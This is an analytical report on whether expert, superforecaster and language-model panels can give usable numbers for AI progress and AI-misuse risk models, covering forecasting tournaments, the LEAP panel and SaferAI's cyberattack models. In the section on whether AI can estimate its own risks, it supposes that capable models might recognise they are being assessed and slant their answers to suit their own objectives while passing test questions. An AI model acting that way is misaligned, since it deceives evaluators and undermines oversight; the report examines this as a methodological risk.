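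Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the medians were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may be more optimistic about the technologies they work on, in which case superior knowledge explains less of their better results on AI than the table suggests.

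Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

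However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. As with energy costs, an analyst should check what a trend line predicts before paying for a panel.

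### What the results mean for weighting experts

The institute also checked whether the participants who did best on the resolved questions gave different estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This makes it less likely that seed scores can settle the dispute about AI extinction. Weighting experts by performance changes a panel's answer only if accurate forecasters hold different views from inaccurate ones. If the most accurate quarter of the panel gives about the same median as the least accurate quarter, relying on the most accurate quarter will produce about the same answer as using the whole panel.

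The result doesn't show that the transfer assumption is false, because nobody knows the true risk of extinction. Accurate short-run forecasters could still be better judges of that risk. Their estimates might cluster near the truth while everyone else's scatter widely on both sides, in which case the two groups could have the same median. The correlations could also look the same if short-run skill were useless for long-run questions.

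A test of this size also can't rule out a modest relationship. Suppose the correlation between forecasters' true skill and their estimates of AI risk is 0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in their scores on these questions and luck explains the rest. The measured correlation would then average 0.15, which is 0.3 times the square root of a quarter. With 169 participants, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that would be significant at the 5% level, so the study would miss the relationship about half the time. The assumption about luck is hypothetical but not extreme, because the participants differed little in skill and questions on which nothing happened do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

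A bigger problem is that the answer depends on which questions serve as seeds. Suppose an analyst treats each group as one forecaster and weights it by the probability it gave to what happened. If the analyst uses only the four AI tests and counts them as independent, the experts get about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, and the combined probability of extinction from AI is 2.96%. If the four tests together count as one question's worth of evidence, the experts get about 2.8 times the weight, and the combined probability is 2.3%. If the analyst uses all 38 questions and concludes that the groups are equally good, it is 1.7%. The Classical Model scores quantiles instead, but its users would face the same choice.

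An analyst could reasonably use both AI tests and political questions as seeds for a question about AI causing extinction, because extinction also depends on politics, where superforecasters have their best record. The tournament results can't show which mix of the two is right.

Even if the superforecasters corrected their error about AI progress, they might still disagree with the experts. In a separate set of answers, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at about 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. Faster progress would therefore raise their estimate more than fourfold, but only to about a third of the experts' 3%. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists, and benchmark scores provide no direct evidence about that.

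The tournament also showed that judging forecasters by a substitute for real outcomes can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction and catastrophe risk. Weighting people by that skill would have lowered the panel's estimates. When real outcomes arrived two years later, participants with lower risk estimates had been neither more nor less accurate than those with higher ones.

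The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030. They include US spending on computer research, labor force participation in developed countries, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave a 9% chance that he will, and superforecasters gave 1%. The answers will at least show whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight. That is a more direct test of whether accuracy carries over to longer horizons than any correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100.

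### The newer panel

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, who get new questions roughly once a month. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see who changes their mind and, as results arrive, who was right. It has said it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and find out what they believe about other topics.

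In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divided the variation in the panel's early forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Each accounts for about half of the total. Giving one expert all the weight, as performance weighting did in many Delft studies, would discard the half that comes from disagreement. If the distributions were roughly normal, a typical expert's 90% range would be about 71% as wide as the whole panel's.

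One set of LEAP forecasts proved too low within weeks. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, panelists predicted the best score any AI model would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

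That conclusion rests on a very small test. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score meant five correct answers, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two. When the panelists answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The question counts the best score by any model, and the problems change from quarter to quarter, so there are several chances for a lucky high score. The forecasters should have allowed for that, so their forecast was still poor, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstood AI than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

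The panel's forecasts of task length are harder to fault so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a software task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours.

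The public's median was therefore already too low in May, and the record was within half an hour of passing the other two groups' medians with more than seven months left. The record can't fall, so the final answer will be at least 3.1 hours. It won't be known until the end of the year, and the other two medians could still turn out to be right if progress stalls.

The experts' longer forecasts imply that progress will slow sharply. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December would mean that the horizon doubles about every seven months. But the median expert expected it to reach eight hours only by 2030, which means one doubling every 29 to 39 months after 2026. The two medians may come from different people, so perhaps no expert believes both. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Progress might well slow as much as the experts' forecasts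 imply, for instance if longer tasks require abilities that current models lack. Still, that is a strong assumption, and the experts' forecast for 2030 will be badly wrong if the trend continues.

The superforecasters were more cautious about AI than the experts in 2022, but in these answers they expected faster progress. Their median year for AGI was also slightly earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. In the late-2025 survey, however, the experts still tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. The people on the panels also differ. Even so, an analyst who had learned from the 2022 results to favor experts over superforecasters on AI progress would, four years later, be favoring the slower forecast on some questions.

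### When forecasters were nearly right

In another survey, forecasters did not consistently underestimate AI. The research organization Epoch AI compared the survey's forecasts for the end of 2025 with results on five benchmarks in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics. It was fairly close on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. The only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

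Based on a few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, Epoch AI suspects one cause was that people pointed to how hard they expected the benchmark to be instead of extending the existing trend. An analyst could correct this by showing every expert the trend line first and asking for reasons to depart from it. That might not help when the trend breaks, but it would show where each expert departed from the data.

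The comparison covers about a year, whereas the 2022 tournament's forecasts looked two or three years ahead, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Longer horizons leave more time for unexpected changes. The 2025 forecasters had also seen several years of rapid progress, so their better results could come from the shorter horizon, that experience, or the choice of benchmarks.

Even the answers to short-run questions can be too unsettled to use as seeds. After publishing its comparison, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. For an expert whose 95% quantile was 70%, that revision moved the result from below the quantile to above it. An analyst who uses benchmark scores as seeds therefore has to fix in advance which version of the test counts, who runs it and when.

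Close knowledge of a benchmark does not guarantee a good forecast either. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher reviews predictions she made on January 14, 2026, for the rest of that year. By the following month, she already thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. She went on to work at the organization that maintains the measure she was using, and few people are better placed to follow it. One person's forecasts prove little about experts in general, but they make it less likely that the panels were wrong only because their members were poorly informed.

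### Dates for human-level AI depend on the question

The best-known expert forecasts about AI predict the year when it will match or surpass people, and none can be scored yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

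The habit of predicting a date 20 years away can't explain the whole change. A date predicted that way moves later as time passes, but this one moved 14 years earlier, and the distance to it fell from more than 40 years to 24. Researchers had clearly changed their minds, although that doesn't make the newer date accurate. The newer date also reflects opinion in 2023, before several years of rapid progress, so analysts should no longer treat it as the field's current view.

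*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects, anchoring and selection bias among the weaknesses of such surveys. In the 2017 survey, for example, the dates given by researchers from Asia and North America differed far more than that survey's median differed from another survey's. A panel with more members from one continent could therefore report a different date even if there were no new evidence about AI.

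LEAP worded its AGI question carefully, but readers can easily misunderstand the resulting date of 2050 because it is conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a year assuming this would happen. The median expert put a 50% chance on 2050 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by 80% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year with an even chance overall would be around 2057, as a rough estimate from combining medians. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition and makes the forecast about seven years too early.

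The definition is also demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A system that fell short in only a few occupations would not count, even if it had already transformed the economy.

Forecasters must also predict what other panelists will say, which is not the same as what AI will be able to do. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question after readers noticed that it had not properly reflected this framing. Cooke's advice to ask experts only about possible measurements would exclude such questions. The institute has a good reason for using them, because no instrument measures general intelligence and a panel's verdict at least provides an answer. But a forecaster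 could be right about the technology and still score badly because the other panelists were slow to recognize it.

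## Does structured elicitation give usable numbers for AI risk models?

Experts contributing to a risk model make many smaller judgments instead of a single very large one, such as when AGI will arrive. Reactor engineers worked this way when they estimated how often pumps and valves fail. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has taken this approach to cyberattacks. Its studies are among the first to apply the engineering procedure to AI almost unchanged.

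### From an attack scenario to a dollar figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method. The analysts start with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set in which the attack is realistic and AI could make a difference. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year.

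Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the total rises to about $101 million, roughly five times as much. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who are moderately wrong about each factor can be very wrong about the total.

The analysts further divide the chance of success into steps, such as entering a network and then moving through it. The attacker has to complete every step, so they multiply the probabilities, as in an event tree. They ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. The product is right only if experts take this to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. Attackers who get that far are probably more skilled than average, so the total will be too low if an expert pictures an average attacker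 at each step.

Next, the analysts estimate a baseline value for each factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. They rely mostly on incident reports and other historical data, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, they once falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a specialist, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. Other analysts could usefully copy this test, but it involved only one reviewer and covered only the baseline estimates, for which historical data exist.

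The experts then judge what AI adds. The analysts describe an AI system by the hardest benchmark task it can solve. For cyberattacks they used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The experts typically estimate how likely a criminal group is to succeed at one step of an attack if it has full access to an AI system that can solve a particular task. They assume that the system solves this task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. Their estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty give the points on a curve. When a new AI system appears, an analyst can look up its benchmark score and read the risk off the curve without consulting the experts again.

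That would be valuable because a panel can take months, and new AI systems arrive faster. But the curve stays accurate only while the link between benchmark scores and real attacks stays the same. Defenders will also use better AI, and SaferAI's cyber models don't account for their response. The two benchmarks also don't measure how well a system deceives people, which some of the scenarios depend on. Experts therefore have to guess how well a system would write a fraudulent email from how well it finds software flaws.

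### What the human panels produced

SaferAI first tried the method in a pilot, released in March 2025, on a single step, malware development. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI and estimated how that chance would change with AI systems that could solve increasingly hard Cybench tasks. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares the pilot's two panels. Both gave higher estimates for harder tasks, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, a large gap relative to the 25% starting point. The true values are unknown, so nobody can tell which panel was more accurate.

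The pilot's experts also questioned one of the conditions. Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, but the experts said one task had taken people longer than its technical difficulty warranted. An AI system that solves such a task may be less capable than the task's ranking suggests, so experts who accept the ranking and experts who don't are answering different questions.

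In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, but asked human experts about only one, a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part, so the panel was a convenience sample.

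The ransomware model had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. For each estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, and their reasons. The study followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading an online workshop between the two rounds of estimates. To limit the work, the analysts did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

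Murray and colleagues gave the nine experts equal weight instead of weighting them by performance. SaferAI's method includes simple calibration exercises, but only as preparation, and the team describes no seed variables for scoring the experts. A computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces an average of the experts' distributions. Using one expert's answers for a whole run also preserves correlations between judgments, since someone who expects AI to attract many new attackers may also expect it to help each of them more.

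The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a guess about how many new criminals AI will attract has no such limit.

These disagreements have a large effect on the total. With AI assistance, the average of the simulated damage figures was above their 75th percentile. One very high estimate can raise an average this way. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks it will multiply it by 100, the average multiplier is about 13, although the median is 2. Seed scores might show whether to trust the ninth expert. Without them, the analyst has no evidence for choosing between an average dominated by that expert's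 estimate and a median unaffected by it.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average, which would be 1 if the ranges widened consistently with distance. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts took much more account of disagreement than others. The team used this check in place of a comparison with true values, but it measures modesty rather than accuracy. They acknowledge that an expert could score well while the whole panel was wrong.

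Written answers exposed some likely mistakes. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI system's capability made no difference. That might be a considered opinion, but the panel weighted its nine experts equally, so the estimate counts for a ninth of the result whether or not it was a mistake.

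### Why a model can show AI reducing risk

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human panel with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They prompted it to answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies.

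The simulated specialists explained the decrease by saying that existing AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Another cause is that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which by itself can lower an average.

For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose average is (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a minimum of 1, a best guess of 2 and a maximum of 21, which gives an average of 5. A simulated specialist estimates that AI will make things worse and raises the best guess to 3, with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 4. The average nonetheless falls by 40%, to 3, because the new range leaves out the baseline's highest values.

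Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures in decisions and suggest that the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to improve first. Comparing rough numbers is often sensible because errors that affect all the scenarios equally cancel out, but the width of the ranges affects some scenarios more than others. A defender who gave espionage a low priority because AI appeared to reduce it might be responding to an artifact of the simulation. At the least, the analyst should check whether the scenarios stay in the same order when the baseline and the AI estimates have ranges of the same shape.

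The average also misses some of the worst outcomes. The experts state how unsure they are about typical damage, but a few extreme attacks may account for much of the actual damage. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk in such cases and recommend modeling extreme events separately.

### Biological attacks

The method has less to work with in biology. Murray and colleagues expect to find fewer people who understand both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity. Historical data are also scarcer. Criminals attempt ransomware attacks all the time, whereas serious biological attacks are so rare that the record mainly sets an upper limit on the baseline rate. Fifty years without a certain kind of attack would rule out an annual chance above about 6% at the usual 5% significance level, but would be consistent with one expert's estimate of 3% and another's of 0.03%.

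Analysts can still make conditional estimates. Murray and colleagues describe one from 2025 by Luca Righetti, who supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. He then estimated how much this would increase the probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Researchers could in principle measure such a gain in skill, using harmless substitutes for the virus. The rest of the estimate depends on how many people would want to cause an epidemic and how many of those would try, which no laboratory study can measure.

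The condition in a conditional estimate can also go out of date. In SaferAI's December study, "state of the art" meant an AI system that solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. In May 2024, GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. At that rate of progress, an estimate that begins "if AI could do this" can become a statement about existing systems between a study's first round and its publication, so readers need to know whether the condition is still hypothetical.

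### A panel that ranks risks

More experts would reduce the influence of any one person, but a large panel can't spend weeks on every question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Its main purpose was to rank 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and to identify who is most exposed and who should deal with them.

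For each risk, the experts also divided 100% probability among five levels of harm for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophe, the highest level, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

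These numbers are harder to use in a risk model than they look, because the definition of catastrophe includes both a financial loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, and the first is far more common. One expert who says 20% may be thinking of a market crash and another of a pandemic. An analyst can't use the answer as a factor in a model without knowing which the expert meant. The description of the safety measures was also deliberately brief, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

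Readers also can't add the 18 risks together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a weapon, for example, counts as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years. If they all arose from the same event, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures and describe them as a summary of what experts believe rather than as calibrated frequencies.

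The ranking is reliable only in broad terms. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. The order also depends on which question the experts answered. Overreliance on AI came 20th in severity but eighth when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. One reason may be that the experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields but could choose their top concerns from the whole list.

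A government could reasonably use this study to decide which risks deserve a closer look. SaferAI's experts answered narrower questions that specified the attacker, target, baseline and level of AI capability. A reader who disagrees with the total can trace the disagreement to a particular factor. This makes their numbers easier to criticize and correct, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Language models as panelists

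Nine human experts took weeks to fill in one SaferAI model, which makes simulated experts appealing. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models can do the work. They gave each model several expert roles, collected separate estimates with reasons, and had another instance summarize the arguments before a second round of estimates. Their main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

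Nobody knows the true values of most risk factors, so the researchers first tested the panel on numbers that can be checked: the published scores of AI systems on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the others and asked it to estimate the missing one. The correlation between the estimates and the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark and the language model. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

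The highest correlations partly reflect easy distinctions. BountyBench has three kinds of task, on which AI systems have very different success rates, so predicting the average for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. The panels did better than this, with a correlation of about 0.96 across the whole benchmark. But within a single kind of task their correlation averaged 0.71, so they were less good at telling one AI system from another than you would expect from the overall correlation.

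Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks. The correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. Restoring the system names recovered most of the accuracy, while benchmark descriptions made little difference. The language models therefore seem to have relied on information about how capable the named systems were. That information is relevant, and a human specialist would use it too. But placing a familiar system between two others is much easier than estimating how many criminals a future system will attract. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors on systems that scored higher than any they had been shown, and a risk model for future AI requires that kind of extrapolation.

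The panelists also gave ranges of plausible values, but these contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated. They call the point estimates well calibrated in the sense that, when they grouped similar estimates, the average estimate in each group was close to the average true score. A panel can pass that test and still be badly overconfident about individual cases. SaferAI's simulation uses the ranges as well as the best guesses, so overconfident ranges would make its total overconfident too.

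On SaferAI's pilot questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.1's differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points and were generally higher. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other panel by at least 11.6 points. Its closeness to one panel does not show that either panel is right.

On the December ransomware questions, the language models again stayed close to the human medians for probabilities and moved away from them for quantities. The direction depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given lower quantities than the human experts, by up to 70%, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones for the most capable AI systems. In SaferAI's own comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. (Fritz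 is also a co-author of the December study, so the two evaluations are not fully independent.)

The five roles add less variety than five people would. For the December questions, panelists with different roles but the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after reading the summary. Panelists with the same role but different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst would therefore get a wider range of opinion by using several language models than by inventing more roles for one. Close agreement after discussion is especially poor evidence of certainty here, so Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round spread and differences between models instead.

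### When a rerun helps

One clear advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst can repeat a study in which something went wrong. In the December study, both language models gave estimates for the ransom payment that were below the level without AI. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the simulated panelists multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

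The organizers of the ice-sheet workshops found a similar misunderstanding about the word "discharge" and had to correct one expert's answers with a computer model. Rewording a question and asking again is better than correcting the answers afterward. A language model could be useful for testing a questionnaire before people see it, even if no one trusts its estimates.

An analyst who looks for mistakes to fix only where the simulated panel differs from the human one will miss any mistake the two share. The corrected panel will then look more reliable than it is. A fairer test would settle the wording before comparing the answers.

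Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the 2018 ice-sheet elicitation, with the language models giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. They weighted the panelists equally and matched the panel sizes by drawing samples of five from 14 of the human experts. For 2050 in the warmer scenario, the human median was 120 millimeters of sea-level rise, and both language models gave about 65. For 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study may have been in the language models' training data, which makes the disagreement more striking.

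GPT-5.1's medians were already below the human ones, and they fell by 11% to 28% when the researchers added ice-sheet observations published after 2018. A new briefing therefore changes the answers, as it should. Lorenz and Fritz say this refined the estimates, but nobody yet knows whether the lower figures are more accurate.

| Check on the language models | Result | Is the true value known? |
|---|---|---|
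| Estimate a hidden benchmark score | Correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 | Yes |
| Repeat without names | Correlations of 0.30 or lower | Yes |
| Compare with human cyber panels | Close on probabilities, less so on quantities | No |
| Repeat the ice-sheet study | About half the human median for 2050 in the warmer scenario | Not yet |

Only the first two checks measure accuracy, and they do so on benchmark scores. The other two involve the kinds of quantity that risk models need, but they measure agreement with people whose accuracy on those quantities nobody has tested. An analyst who relies on a simulated panel because it predicts benchmark scores well is making the same transfer assumption as one who judges human experts by seed variables. Lorenz and Fritz accept this, and say that a reliable estimator must pass their checks but that passing does not prove reliability.

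### Can AI estimate its own risks?

Simulated experts also raise an objection that human experts do not, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. The analyst is using a language model to judge how dangerous language models are. If developers have trained a model in a way that makes it underrate how much AI can help criminals, its risk estimates will be too low. More capable systems may also recognize that someone is using their answers to assess them and adjust those answers to suit their own objectives.

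The objection matters most for the effect of AI on an attack, where SaferAI uses simulated experts most, and matters little for sea level or a factor such as the number of small businesses. The simulated specialists' view that AI tools would hinder skilled spies might be correct, or it might come from training data about older and weaker systems, and tests on benchmark scores can't show which.

Human experts can be biased as well. An AI company's employee may have reasons to play down a risk, and a safety researcher to play it up. An analyst can recruit people from different employers and professions, but thousands of specialists simulated by one model may all share that model's bias. Using models from several companies helps only to the extent that they were trained on different data.

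A simulated expert could also answer the test questions accurately and slant its other answers, as a human expert with a stake in the outcome could. Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems rule out simulated panels, since the alternative is often no estimates. They recommend using the panels with human oversight, and note that officials may distrust a machine's estimate even if it is as accurate as a person's. For now, language models could reasonably draft estimates and find ambiguous questions, while people judge the factors that most affect the total.

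### Who can check the numbers?

Few specialists understand both AI and the field it might harm, so suitable experts are hard to find. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested superforecasters as partial substitutes, but it is unclear whether generalists can judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack. In the December study, superforecasters instead questioned the specialists about their reasons, which makes better use of each group's strengths.

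The small pool also limits how much one study can confirm another. The lead authors on the SaferAI studies and the workshop paper are also contributing authors on the 272-expert study, and many of that study's contributing authors served on its panel. SaferAI staff also helped write the workshop paper. People in a new field often work together, and this isn't evidence of bias, but agreement between these studies counts for less than agreement between groups that had never met.

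A bigger problem is that nobody has compared the models with what happened. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records. The disasters that concern AI risk modelers have mostly not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues say the records of near misses are poor. They suggest starting with internal checks, such as varying each estimate to see how much the total changes, since an error matters less in a factor that hardly affects the total. These checks can show where a model is fragile, but a model could pass all of them and still be wrong.

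Partial validation goes further by testing one component at a time. Researchers could recruit participants, give half of them access to an AI system, and compare how many in each half succeed at a safe version of a single step of an attack. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before such trials so that they can't adjust the model afterward to fit the result. If 25% of people succeed without AI and the panel predicts 40% with it, a trial with about 150 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of that size is expensive but feasible.

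The trial would not exactly match the expert's question. Experts imagine an AI system that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails beyond it, whereas real systems solve some hard tasks and fail some easy ones. Recruited participants may also be less skilled or determined than criminals. A trial can only use an AI system that already exists, so it can't test the part of the curve that describes future systems.

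Trials also can't measure the factors on which experts disagree most. They can measure a chance of success, but not how many people will take up cybercrime because of AI or how much victims will pay. The best available evidence on these factors comes from tracking real attacks. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in the number of attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, large enough for companies that track such groups to notice. This prediction is useful because those companies' data could show it to be wrong.

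Even then, the cause of a rise would be uncertain because AI systems, defenses and criminal methods all change at the same time. Attacks may increase for reasons other than AI, and a successful defense may hide a real effect of AI. The clearest result would be a failed prediction. If a model implied ten times as much damage and several years of consistent records showed no increase, the analysts would have to revise the model.

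How much checking a risk model needs depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues argue that a rough estimate, or one that covers only some of the ways an attack could happen, may be enough to decide which defense to improve first. A rule that forbids releasing an AI system above a certain level of risk requires much more checking, because an estimate that leaves out some of the danger could allow the release of a system that exceeds the limit.

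The European Union's code of practice does not settle which standard applies. It asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $1 billion in expected annual damage. For the same AI system, a human panel might estimate $3 billion and a simulated panel $200 million, a gap of the size SaferAI found between its own two panels. Unless the regulator specified which panel to use, the developer could choose the simulated one and release the system.

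## Could seed questions be built for AI?

When a human panel and a simulated one disagree, an analyst can choose between them by scoring both on questions with known answers. For AI risk models, the analyst would first have to write those questions.

A good seed question is close to the target question. The experts can't look up its answer, but the analyst will have it before the client uses the weights. The experts' scores on it also need to stay relevant for a reasonable time, because AI may change too quickly for last year's scores to apply to this year's systems.

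### Domain seeds and adjacent seeds

Users of the Classical Model distinguish domain seeds, which come from the target's own subject, from adjacent seeds, which come from a neighboring one. They also distinguish predictions from questions about the past. Hanea and Nane describe an ideal set of domain predictions. In their example, experts meet in November 2019 to estimate what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The seed questions are about the percentages from 2015 to 2018, which the WHO will publish in December 2019.

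A domain can be narrow. Confidential reports on Salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces provide domain seeds for a target about those provinces, but Hanea and Nane would call the same seeds adjacent for a target about the whole country. By that standard, an AI system's score on a hacking benchmark is only an adjacent seed for a target about criminals breaking into companies.

We can't tell from a seed question's label whether accuracy on it will carry over to the target question. The vaccination questions count as domain seeds even though the target is more than ten years later. That gap may matter little if vaccination rates change slowly, but in AI, the same quantity two years later may depend on systems with very different abilities.

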